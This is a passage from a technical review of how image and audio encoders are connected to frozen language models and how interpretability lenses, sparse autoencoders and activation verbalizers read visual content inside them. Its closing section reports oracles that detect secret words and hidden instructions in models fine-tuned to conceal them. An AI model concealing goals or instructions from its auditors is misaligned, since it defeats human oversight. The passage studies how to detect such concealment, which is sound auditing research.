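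GPT-J could describe pictures from BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, far better than from an encoder with random weights. Training BEIT on category labels more than doubled its caption scores with no change of architecture, so language supervision clearly matters. Freezing the models did little harm to captioning. When Merullo and colleagues also trained the CLIP encoder and added adapters inside GPT-J, the COCO score was 47.5, below the 54.9 they got by training only the matrix.

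The question-answering results look poor. CLIP beat the blind control by only 3.3 points, and BEIT was 5.3 points below it. Much of this is due to the mix of questions, since GPT-J can often guess a yes-or-no answer. GPT-J correctly answered 10.2% of questions beginning "what animal is" without an image, 16.8% with BEIT and 63.6% with CLIP. On "what color is the" questions, CLIP raised accuracy from 30.5% to 40.3%, while BEIT lowered it slightly. On "how many" questions, CLIP lowered accuracy from 33.6% to 23.3%. The matrix carried object identity into GPT-J quite well, and colour to some extent, but apparently not number.

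Merullo and colleagues tested each encoder on pictures of 50 kinds of animal. GPT-J's caption named the right animal for 59% of pictures with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet-50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with random weights. For all three trained encoders, the wrong animals averaged about 0.8 in similarity to the right ones. This scale is based on distance in a taxonomy of word meanings, and 1 means the same concept. The wrong animals also shared about 60% to 70% of the listed properties, such as stripes or claws. The researchers conclude that BEIT conveys how an animal looks but not which named kind it is.

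The similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's results for individual animals include a "Random" column with values of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, and if these come from picking an animal at random, any two animals are fairly close on this scale. The captions of everyday photographs are better evidence because random words score only about 0.4. On those captions, BEIT came close to the other encoders for most kinds of noun, even when it missed the exact word. Linear probes also found less detailed category information in BEIT than in the other trained encoders, so at least some of BEIT's failures began in the encoder rather than in the connection.

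### A larger connector into GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues test how well this approach works with a much larger language model, GLM-5.2. Their 50-million-parameter connector converts each image patch separately. The image encoder comes from Kimi K2.6, a multimodal model, so it had already been used with a language model.

They trained the connector in two stages. The first used 131,072 conversations about images, written by another model, Kimi K3. The answers contained no reasoning, and as a side effect the connector suppressed the reasoning that the language model normally produced before answering. The second stage restored it through reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems, each shown only as an image, with a reward for reasoning and for the right answer. Visual tokens can evidently carry something like an instruction as well as the content of a picture, which is another reason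 not to assume that every gain in score comes from visual information.

BLINK is a benchmark of 14 visual tasks, such as judging depth or matching points. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

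Connectors improved MMMU-Pro scores for more than one language model. The score rose from 39.7% to 56.9% with Nemotron-3-Ultra and from 41.9% to 62.9% with the newer GLM-5.3.

The gains vary a lot by subject. Images raised the score on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7%, presumably because the figures were in the image, but lowered it on art questions from 63.3% to 56.7%. On BLINK, images added 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth.

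Adding the image lowered GLM-5.2's score by 14.1 points, from about 42.5% to 28.4%, on relative reflectance, the task of judging which of two surfaces is lighter or darker regardless of the lighting. Lee and colleagues describe this as the model receiving visual information but then overriding it with its prior expectations. The scores don't really support that explanation, because the model did better without the image, when it had only its prior to follow. They show that the visual tokens changed the answers, but not that the tokens contained correct information about reflectance.

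The result for several images is also hard to interpret because it combines failures to compare images with failures to finish a response. Nearly half of the responses (44.5%) contained no readable answer, and the scoring program replaced these with random choices. If those choices were right at the rate expected by chance, GLM-5.2 was right about 42% of the time when it did answer, which is still close to the blind score. The connector was trained only on single images.

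### Dormant information or new learning?

Lee and colleagues then retrained the connector on single tasks, with 1,000 examples each, and left both models frozen. They merged each question's pictures into one image and scored the probability of each listed answer, which avoids unreadable responses. The BLINK scores, in percent, changed as follows:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in two pictures | 26.2 | 56.4 |
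| Judging which pictures are similar | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Matching art styles | 53.8 | 76.9 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 23.7 | 40.3 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Relative reflectance | 27.6 | 35.8 |

The connector's design gives some support to the idea that the frozen models could already match points and that retraining made this ability usable. The connector gets all its information about the pictures from the frozen encoder, so any detail that helped GLM-5.2 was already in the encoder's output. The connector also handles each patch separately and can't compare two points, so the comparison must happen in the encoder, which received both pictures as one image, or in the language model.

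An encoder's output may contain enough information to match two points without that information being in a usable form, as is true of raw pixels. The connector has 49.5 million weights and can learn to strengthen weak features of a patch or combine several features into a new one.

Some of the gain may also have little to do with matching, since training on point matching raised the score on the other 13 tasks from 41.8% to 45.5%. The connector may have adapted to merged pictures, or it may have learned to signal what type of answer is expected. The study reports no blind control for these runs, though guessing from the text is unlikely to explain a score of 56.4% with four answer options.

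The same retraining with a smaller language model, Qwen3-32B, raised the point-matching score almost as much, from 26.2% to 53.5%, so this improvement probably doesn't depend on anything special to GLM-5.2. The score for matching parts of similar objects hardly changed (26.6% to 28.1%), so the larger language model may contribute something there. But each figure comes from one training run, and the results are not always consistent. For parts with the same function, GLM-5.2's score rose on BLINK but fell from 22.2% to 19.4% on a separate test set.

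Probing the connector's output before and after retraining would be more informative. If the probe matched the points equally well both times, the visual tokens already held usable information before retraining, and GLM-5.2 had failed to use it. Fu and colleagues found this in other vision-language models, where the direct readout still worked after the connector. If the probe also improved, retraining had made the information easier to read. Training only a constant vector, the same for every patch, would show how much of the improvement comes from a cue about the task.

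### Adapters at every layer

When a connector alone performs poorly, the cause may be the encoder, the connector or the frozen model that receives the tokens. In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart for audio. They took a frozen 28-layer model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and added sound through a frozen audio encoder and a connector with 16.4 million parameters. They then tested whether the correct caption was among the ten nearest to a clip.

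In the comparison version, they put another small adapter after every layer:

h ← h + W_up g(W_down LN(h))

LN rescales the activation h, W_down shrinks it from 2,048 numbers to 384, g is a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result again. The adapters run only when the input contains sound, so the model's vectors for text and images stay the same.

In three pairs of runs, the adapters raised the share of clips with the right caption in the top ten by 3.4, 4.6 and 5.4 points, from an average of 61.1% to 65.6%. They also brought the number of trained parameters to 60.6 million, but extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain. Enlarging the connector by 11.8 million parameters in earlier experiments had not helped, while small adapters with 14.8 million parameters added 2.5 points.

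Switching to the Dasheng encoder did not help either, although Dasheng does better at sound retrieval than Whisper-family encoders in published comparisons that use simple connectors. It reached 46.9%, against 63.1% for the original encoder, which belongs to the Whisper family. The test was uneven because the original encoder is about seven times larger and the training settings had been tuned for it. The original encoder had also been trained together with a language model from the same Qwen family as the search model. A connection between two models can work well because they share a training history, and in that case it is little evidence of what separately trained models have in common.

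Tonmoy and colleagues conclude that the frozen layers are the bottleneck. Their results suggest that adding trainable parameters to those layers helps more than widening the connector. But because every layer had an adapter, the results don't show which layers fall short. They also don't show what kind of processing is missing. The connector alone also achieved most of the final score. Since this model matches vectors and never writes text, the result may not apply to GLM-5.2.

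In a second experiment, with thermal images, the gain was much larger. The success rate in finding the matching ordinary photograph rose from 16.5% to about 39%. The baseline model had no trained parts, so this comparison can't show whether the adapters needed to be inside the layers.

### Does a connection show that the models are alike?

The connector's success in the GLM-5.2 study is weak evidence that the two models' representations are similar. The connector is a large nonlinear network that can rearrange the encoder's vectors in complicated ways, and its training started from Kimi's own trained connector. LiMBeR's single linear matrix is a stricter test, but it still has many adjustable parameters. For CLIP, it has 3,072 × 4,096 entries, about 12.6 million.

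A small example shows why that matters. Suppose an encoder gives taxis the vector (1, 0, 0), buses (0, 1, 0) and dogs (0, 0, 1), so that all three are equally far apart. A language model responds with "taxi" to (1, 0), "bus" to (0.9, 0.4) and "dog" to (−1, 0), so for this model taxis and buses are close together. The matrix

W = [ 1  0.9  −1 ; 0  0.4  0 ]

converts all three correctly, although the two arrangements are different. In general, a matrix can send as many independent vectors as the encoder has dimensions to any targets whatever. With 3,072 dimensions, naming 50 animals correctly hardly restricts how the two models arrange them.

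Concepts missing from the adapter's training data are a better test. If the encoder places vans halfway between taxis and buses, W maps them to (0.95, 0.2), which is correct only if the language model also places vans there. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with new categories, though their map was nonlinear. LiMBeR's tests are less clear because its 3 million training captions probably mention most of the things in its test pictures.

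The training loss may also let an adapter produce the right output without reproducing the vectors that the second network expects. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could join layers from very different depths of two image classifiers and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the connecting layer was finding other vectors that happened to give the right output.

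Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by comparing two ways to train the connecting layer T between frozen networks:

task loss: minimise E[ loss( g_rest(T f(x)), y ) ]

direct matching: minimise E[ ‖T f(x) − g(x)‖ ]

Here f(x) is the first network's activation for image x, g(x) is the second network's activation for the same image, g_rest is the second network's remaining layers, and y is the correct label. Direct matching trains the adapter to reproduce g(x), while task loss only trains it to produce an activation from which g_rest predicts y.

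As a basic check, they compared the layers of a network with one another, since each layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching always gave this result, but task loss gave it only 63.8% of the time in one type of classifier and 24.2% in another. They propose that training on task loss produces unusual activations that still lead to the right answer.

LiMBeR and the GLM-5.2 study both use task loss. Direct matching would need a target activation, and a text-only language model has none for a photograph, though the activation for its caption could stand in. The risk that the adapter merely fools the frozen network may be lower for captions than for Balogh and Jelasity's classifiers, which sort tiny pictures into ten classes. Fooling a network into one of ten answers is presumably easier than getting a good sentence out of GPT-J by accident. But Merullo and colleagues also found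 a reason for caution when they compared, without any trained map, which animals are close together in each image encoder with which are close in GPT-J. The correlations were very low and did not follow the captioning results.

Even two language models can be hard to line up. To give their connectors a good start, Lee and colleagues fitted a matrix W and a constant c that convert the word embeddings of Kimi into those of another model, over 95,369 shared tokens:

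relative error = Σ ‖We + c − e′‖² / Σ ‖e′‖²

A perfect fit would give an error of 0, and always predicting a vector of zeros would give an error of 1. For the Qwen3 models, the error was between 0.77 and 0.89. No such figure is reported for GLM-5.2. The Qwen3 results rule out the simple idea that all language models use the same word vectors up to a linear map.

The bad fit is much weaker evidence against linear equivalence in general. The fit covers only the vectors that enter the first layer, before the models have processed any context. It also counts every dimension and every token, however rare, so the models could share an important part of their organisation and still fit badly overall. A bad fit doesn't prevent a useful connection either, since this fit still served as a starting point for training.

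The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) is a well-known version of the idea that separately trained models come to organise their representations in similar ways. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes it, the hypothesis holds that networks will converge on a common representation of the world as they grow larger and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) summarises the original evidence, which was that more capable language models align more closely with larger vision models, even without joint training.

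The usual test needs no connector. Take N photographs with captions, and for each one find the k nearest photographs in the vision model and the k nearest captions in the language model. The score is the average overlap:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

V(i) and T(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours per item, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. On two sets of photographs with good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. The shared part seems small. On Wikipedia images with noisier captions, about 100 dimensions were enough to account for most of the agreement, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120. This would fit the poor match between whole sets of word embeddings.

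Researchers disagree about whether better language models align more closely. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that the trend weakens for recent models. Herbst and colleagues agree for short, noisy captions, but find that alignment correlates clearly with general knowledge (r = 0.66) when captions are detailed. They find no significant correlation with skill at mathematics.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models trained on two kinds of data should learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if three conditions hold: both kinds of data show the same world, the training pairs for each kind relate the same states of that world, and the models learn to predict one member of a pair from the other. Language models learn to predict the next token instead, which may be why they align only partly with vision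 models.

The agreement also depends on how fine the comparison is. *Back into Plato's Cave* increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions and found that the overlap among a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours dropped. But the overlap stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of the items. The models appear to agree on which items are broadly alike, but much less on which are closest. Similarly, when the picture showed a bus, GPT-J's captions from BEIT often mentioned a vehicle, but the wrong kind.

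## Measuring where visual content becomes readable inside the language model

If GLM-5.2 receives a photograph of a dog through its connector and answers "a dog", the answer doesn't show how much its 78 layers contributed to recognizing the dog. Lee and colleagues describe two possibilities. The encoder and connector may deliver only surface features, such as edges and brown fur, which the language model gradually assembles into the concept of a dog. Or they may deliver the concept itself, which the language model only translates into its own vocabulary.

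One way to decide is to find the first layer where "dog" becomes readable from the visual tokens. Probes could do this, but a lens needs no labels, because it reads an activation through vectors or derivatives that the language model already has. The answer depends heavily on the method, and published results range from the input layer to about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Lenses built from the model's vocabulary

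A language model has two vectors for each word w in its vocabulary. The embedding e_w stands for the word in the input, and the unembedding vector u_w gives the word's score in the output. Either can serve as a lens for an activation h:

embedding lens: score(w) = cos(h, e_w)

logit lens: score(w) = u_w · h

The researcher ranks the vocabulary by score and looks at the top few words.

The embedding lens may not suit visual tokens. They enter the model where word embeddings normally go, but they needn't resemble word embeddings, and in GLM-5.2 they don't. Lee and colleagues found the closest word embedding to each visual token, after subtracting the average embedding from both. The cosine similarity averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same lengths.

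The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. This is reasonable near the end of the model, because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, but less so early on. The lens also tends to return whatever word is likely to come next. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the logit lens returned "potato" at a visual token covering the printed word "couch".

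### Pulling a word back through the layers

The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it with a matrix of averaged derivatives for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one number of the activation at position t on one number of the final activation, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the activation in that prompt. The score is

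score(w) = u_w · (J_ℓ h) = (J_ℓᵀ u_w) · h

The right-hand form takes the word's output direction, pulls it back through the remaining layers, and compares the result with h. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

For example, suppose the visual token for a taxi is h = (1, 0), and the output vectors are (0, 1) for "taxi" and (0.3, 0) for "road". The logit lens scores "taxi" at 0 and "road" at 0.3, so it returns "road". But suppose the remaining layers turn every activation by 90 degrees:

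J = [ 0  −1 ; 1  0 ]

Then Jh = (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens scores "taxi" at 1 and "road" at 0.

The vectors J_ℓᵀu_w also provide a way to compare models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models approximately agree in these coordinates, up to a rotation. That would be a much closer match than the one between the raw word embeddings of Kimi and Qwen3.

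The method only covers concepts that are a single entry in the vocabulary. It also relies on derivatives, which describe small changes, and a whole activation is not a small change. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

Visual tokens cause a further problem. According to Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, uninformative words such as "photo" and "image" come near the top for almost every picture, and the object's name is buried below them. They attribute this to a large component that all images share, and subtract the average activation μ_ℓ over a set of ordinary photographs:

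score(w) = u_w · Norm[ J_ℓ (h − μ_ℓ) ]

Norm is the model's final normalisation. After the subtraction, the object's name tends to rank much higher. Taking derivatives back through the connector into the image encoder also lets the same vocabulary describe activations on both sides of the connector.

Even a good ranking can leave out part of the content. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag, asked for the country, and rebuilt the activation just before the answer from a small set of word directions. "Maple" had one of the five largest weights but was only 116th in the ranking, so a list of the top ten words would not have included it.

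### The dog in GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to GLM-5.2, averaging the derivatives over 23 images that they passed through the connector. They scored "dog" and "grass" at every patch of two pictures of a dog on grass and recorded which word scored higher. With the logit lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches only from the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, it did so from layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the patches of grass.

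A contest between two words has an obvious weakness, because a model might favour "dog" whatever the picture shows. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test on six pictures of dogs and six of cats:

margin = (share of dog patches where "dog" beats "cat") − (share of cat patches where "dog" beats "cat")

If "dog" won on 90% of the dog patches and 80% of the cat patches, the margin would be only 10 points. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and on cat pictures it favoured "dog" until about layer 45.

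This is decent evidence that something specific to dogs reaches the language model early, though it comes from twelve pictures and one pair of animals. Choosing between two words is also much easier than ranking the right one first in the whole vocabulary, which may be why Lee and colleagues got clear results in layers where Gurnee and colleagues saw mostly noise.

Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the connector's output to separate patches of the object from background. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning a random object patch outscored a random background patch 96% of the time. Probes at later layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. They count this as evidence that concepts are already formed when they reach the language model. The result shows that the connector's output marks where the object is, but a probe can separate object from background without information about what the object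 is, so the dog-and-cat test matters more.

Finally, they averaged the image tokens and the text tokens at each layer and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. It rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. The image and text tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction on average, but this can happen because every token has gained the same component, regardless of content. A plot of the individual tokens also showed that the two groups were still largely separate at the last layer.

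### Looking for the nearest phrase

Krojer and colleagues object to comparing visual tokens with isolated vocabulary entries at all. Inside a language model, the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" has already absorbed the tower and the gold. A patch of a photograph is perhaps more like this than like the bare word. Their method, LatentLens, passes 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model as text and stores the resulting activations at eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. It then scores a visual token h at layer ℓ′ against every stored vector:

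score(j, t, ℓ) = cos( h^(ℓ′), r_j,t^(ℓ) )

Here r_j,t^(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ for word t of phrase j. The stored vector can come from a different layer than the visual token. The output is the five nearest words, each with its phrase.

The experiments covered 15 vision-language models. Nine were built for the study, each connecting one of three frozen image encoders to one of three frozen language models through a small trained connector, and six were existing models. To score a lens, GPT-5 was given the picture with a red box around the patch and its neighbours, along with the lens's top five words. The visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 examples that people had also labelled, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 84.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects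 for chance agreement, was 0.68).

| Lens | Interpretable, average of 15 models | By layer, in the nine trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% | Mostly 60–85% at every layer, about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo pairs |
| Embedding lens | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 |
| Logit lens | 24% | Under 25% in early layers, rising to 60–80% late with OLMo but staying low in three pairs |

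Among the existing models, the LatentLens averages ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two models with over 30 billion parameters. It is unclear why these larger models score lower.

By this measure, visual tokens are readable at the input, before the language model has processed them. But the standard is generous, because one loosely related word out of five is enough. Also, every phrase in the LatentLens collection describes part of a picture, while the other two lenses choose from a vocabulary full of word fragments and punctuation. Some of LatentLens's lead may come from this difference rather than from the use of context.

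The collection can't explain the whole result, because a connector trained for only 100 of 12,000 steps scored just 11.7%. The result also depends heavily on what the connector learns. When Krojer and colleagues trained one only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share fell from 72.3% to about 38%. The remaining matches were a few generic words, such as "upper" and "background". GPT-5 still accepted many of these matches, which suggests that the standard for a match is low.

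A single-matrix connector did as well as the usual three-layer network (72.1%), so the match doesn't depend on a complicated connector. Retraining with a different random seed left the share unchanged, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same.

Visual tokens at the input were usually closest to text representations stored from the middle of the language model, such as layer 8 in one OLMo pair and layer 16 in one Qwen2 pair. They also changed little inside the frozen models, often keeping a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input vectors until the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The encoder and connector seem to have already done something like the processing that the language model's early layers do for words.

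### Dictionaries trained on text

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

f = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and f gives how strongly each entry is active, with most values at zero. The entries often correspond to recognisable topics, and researchers describe them by looking at the texts that activate them.

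Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, followed visual tokens with dictionaries that other researchers had trained on text. They joined CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter, as in LiMBeR. Since the language model stayed frozen, its activations for text still matched the dictionaries. (The match isn't perfect, because the dictionaries came from the version of Gemma without instruction training.)

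At each layer they measured the average error in rebuilding the N visual tokens vᵢ, and the share of the dictionary's d entries in use:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − SAE(vᵢ)‖²

S = (1/d) (1/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ‖₀

‖fᵢ‖₀ is the number of nonzero values in fᵢ. A visual token that resembles ordinary text should have a low error and few nonzero values. For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues ran text versions of the same examples, with the relevant facts written out.

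Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the active entries described what was in the image. They discarded entries that were active for more than 5% of the images or 0.5% of the text data, then took the three most active entries for each image. GPT-4o judged whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18, with error and the number of active entries falling and the rate of matching descriptions rising steeply. They conclude that visual representations are misaligned with the early layers and become ordinary language features only in the middle to late ones.

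The description test is the most informative because it concerns what is in the picture. But Venhoff and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o agreed with people, or how often descriptions matched the wrong picture. The system was also fairly weak. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which asks whether objects are present, it scored 72.6%, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5. A better connector might have produced earlier alignment.

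The dictionary can also come from the multimodal model itself. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, collected activations from many pictures at the point where a frozen language model was about to write a word such as "dog". They stacked these as the columns of a matrix Z and factored it:

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0

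Each of the 20 columns of U is a concept that can be illustrated with the pictures that activate it most and with words from the logit lens. This dictionary can contain distinctions that matter only for pictures, which a dictionary trained on text might lack. But the activations belong to the caption and come from just before the output, so the method doesn't show when the visual tokens became readable.

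### Late alignment and early readability

The layers become easier to compare as shares of each model's depth:

| Instrument | Language model | Where visual content becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Nine frozen pairs | At the input |
| Jacobian lens, "dog" against "grass" | GLM-5.2 | Layer 12 of 78 (15%) |
| Logit lens, "dog" against "cat" | GLM-5.2 | Reliable from about layer 50 of 78 (64%) |
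| Text-trained dictionary | Gemma-2-2b-it | Around layer 18 of 26 (69%) |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an early visual token for a taxi is 10m + c, where m and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The direction m is shared by all visual tokens but absent from text, while c is the direction found in text about taxis. A text-trained dictionary may reconstruct c perfectly, but it has no entry for m, so it misses 100/101 of the token's squared length. The cosine between the average image token and the average text token is also close to zero, so by both measures the visual token is foreign to the language model.

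Its cosine with c, however, is 1/√101 (about 0.1), while its cosine with the direction for buses, which is also at right angles to m and c, is 0. LatentLens uses only the nearest neighbour, so it returns "taxi". The Jacobian lens does too, if the remaining layers remove m and turn c toward the output vector for "taxi". If a later layer replaced m with a component that text tokens also have, the error would fall and the cosine of the averages would rise, but the information about the taxi would not change.

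Some evidence supports this picture. Huang and Wang had to subtract a shared component before object names appeared, and Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors for visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times longer than those for text tokens. Venhoff and colleagues did not scale their error by vector length, so excess length alone would inflate it, but nobody has checked whether the vectors for Gemma's visual tokens are also too long.

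The late rise in matching descriptions needs another explanation, because Venhoff and colleagues had discarded the entries that respond to many images. The choice of layer probably matters, since they compared each visual token with a dictionary for the same layer. If visual tokens already resemble text from the middle of the model when they enter it, a dictionary for layer 2 has few suitable entries, and the match improves only with dictionaries from later layers. This would explain only part of the delay, because the best match in Krojer and colleagues' models was often between a quarter and a little over half of the way through, which is earlier than layer 18 of 26.

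The models differ as well. Lee and colleagues repeated the dog-and-cat test on smaller Qwen3 models with the same encoder and found no comparable early signal. The Jacobian lens was weak on these models, and the logit lens worked better in the late layers. GLM-5.2 may be unusual, or the Jacobian lens may suit it better than it suits Qwen3. None of these studies ran all four instruments on one frozen pair, which would help separate these explanations.

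For GLM-5.2, the dog-and-cat test suggests that the encoder and connector deliver the concepts, at least for common objects with names. It provides little evidence about number or spatial relations. Early readability also doesn't mean that the model can use the information selectively yet. When Huang and Wang followed a vision-language model through training, concepts became readable early, but the model didn't reliably select the one the question asked about until later. Their alignment measures based on the Jacobian lens also tracked this training more clearly than the plain cosine between activations.

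### What a trained adapter adds

A lens can only find content that resembles a word the model knows. Of the nearest words in LatentLens, about 45–50% were nouns, and under 1% described shape or texture. These shares may reflect LatentLens's collection of phrases more than the visual tokens. A connector could pass on the exact slant of a surface in a form that resembles no word, and every lens would miss it. A probe trained on measured slants could find it, if the probe passed the usual controls.

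Training doesn't automatically give a better reading, as the tuned lens shows. This method adds a small adapter at each layer before the logit lens:

ĥ = h + Wh + b

Training adjusts W and b so that the words predicted from ĥ match the model's final prediction at the same position. Krojer and colleagues trained such adapters on about 1.15 million visual tokens. The shares of interpretable tokens, in percent, were:

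| Model pair | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The training target is a likely cause. A vision-language model doesn't generate text at image-patch positions, so its final prediction there needn't describe the patch, and an adapter could match that prediction perfectly without describing the patch either. Gurnee and colleagues found a related problem in text, where the tuned lens tended to skip intermediate reasoning steps and predict the final output. A colour probe is trained to predict a property of the image, but it may simply learn to infer colour from the object, for example that taxis are yellow.

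LatentLens avoids both problems and returns whole phrases, which are often more useful than single words. In 50 examples where the top match was good, Krojer and colleagues judged that the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% and misled in 8%. But the phrase was written about a different picture, so a patch showing a clock may retrieve "stone tower with gold clocks" because of the clock alone, even if nothing in the activation corresponds to gold.

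## Training an adapter so that a model describes its own activations

LatentLens can only return phrases that somebody has already written about other pictures. A language model can write a new description of an activation if the activation is inserted in place of a word in the model's prompt. *Superscopes* (2025) gives the example prompt "The meaning of X is:". The model would normally look up an embedding for X, but the researcher substitutes an activation and lets the model finish the sentence. If the activation encodes a taxi, the model might write "a car that carries passengers for a fare".

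The main experiments with this method use text-only language models. The method also applies to multimodal models because it needs only a vector of the right width and a place to insert it, and visual tokens already have that width.

### Asking without any training

Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced the idea in 2024 as SelfIE, short for self-interpretation of embeddings. *Patchscopes* (2024) put it in a general form. The researcher takes the activation h at one layer and position of a source text, applies a function f, and writes the result into a chosen layer and position of a second prompt:

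x ← f(h)

Here x is the vector that the second prompt would otherwise have at that position. The remaining layers then run as usual. The second prompt can go to the same model or a different one. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of this scheme.

In the untrained version, f only rescales the activation:

f(h) = αh

The right α varies by activation, and the range that works is often narrow. Pepper and colleagues give an example from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They score a description by having a language model write short texts that fit it, then counting how many activate the dictionary entry.

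| Method | Scale | Description | Texts that activate the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| Untrained | 2 | A device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained | 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 1 | Event listeners and callback functions in code | 100% |
| Trained adapter | 3 | Code that defines an event-handling function | 100% |

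The entry responds to code that handles events, such as a mouse click. The descriptions at the wrong scales are fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the right answer can't tell from the wording that they are wrong. Pepper and colleagues picked this example because it is extreme, but they found the same sensitivity to scale across the dictionary.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

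One remedy is to train the model that describes the activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt did this in 2024 with LatentQA, fine-tuning a language model to answer questions about activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) notes that LatentQA also inserts the activations from every position in the source text, unlike SelfIE and Patchscopes, which usually insert only one.

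Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mixture of tasks. Their prompt contains the number of the source layer, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question in ordinary words. After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation vᵢ at each placeholder:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

xᵢ is the oracle's own activation at that placeholder. If xᵢ is (3, 4), its length is 5. An injected vector of (0, 200) first shrinks to (0, 1) and then grows to (0, 5), so the result is (3, 9). Injecting (0, 0.02) gives the same result. The formula therefore removes the need to choose a scale for each activation.

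Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing xᵢ with the vector, as LatentQA does, but the activations at the placeholders became about 100,000 times longer during training. Adding the vector to xᵢ instead solved the problem.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 asked about instructions given to a chatbot, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned most of their oracles with low-rank updates.

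They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though it had trained only on activations from the original model. The best earlier method that reads a model's internals named it 4% of the time. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In three of four such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best other method, including methods that only talk to the model.

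The choice of activations also made a large difference. An oracle trained only on the questions about instructions scored 4.4% on the secret words when given activations from the whole prompt. It scored 21.6% when given the activation from one well-chosen position, about the same as an oracle with broader training scored using the whole prompt. An auditor who did not know the secret word could not find that position by trial and error, because they would have no right answer to check against.

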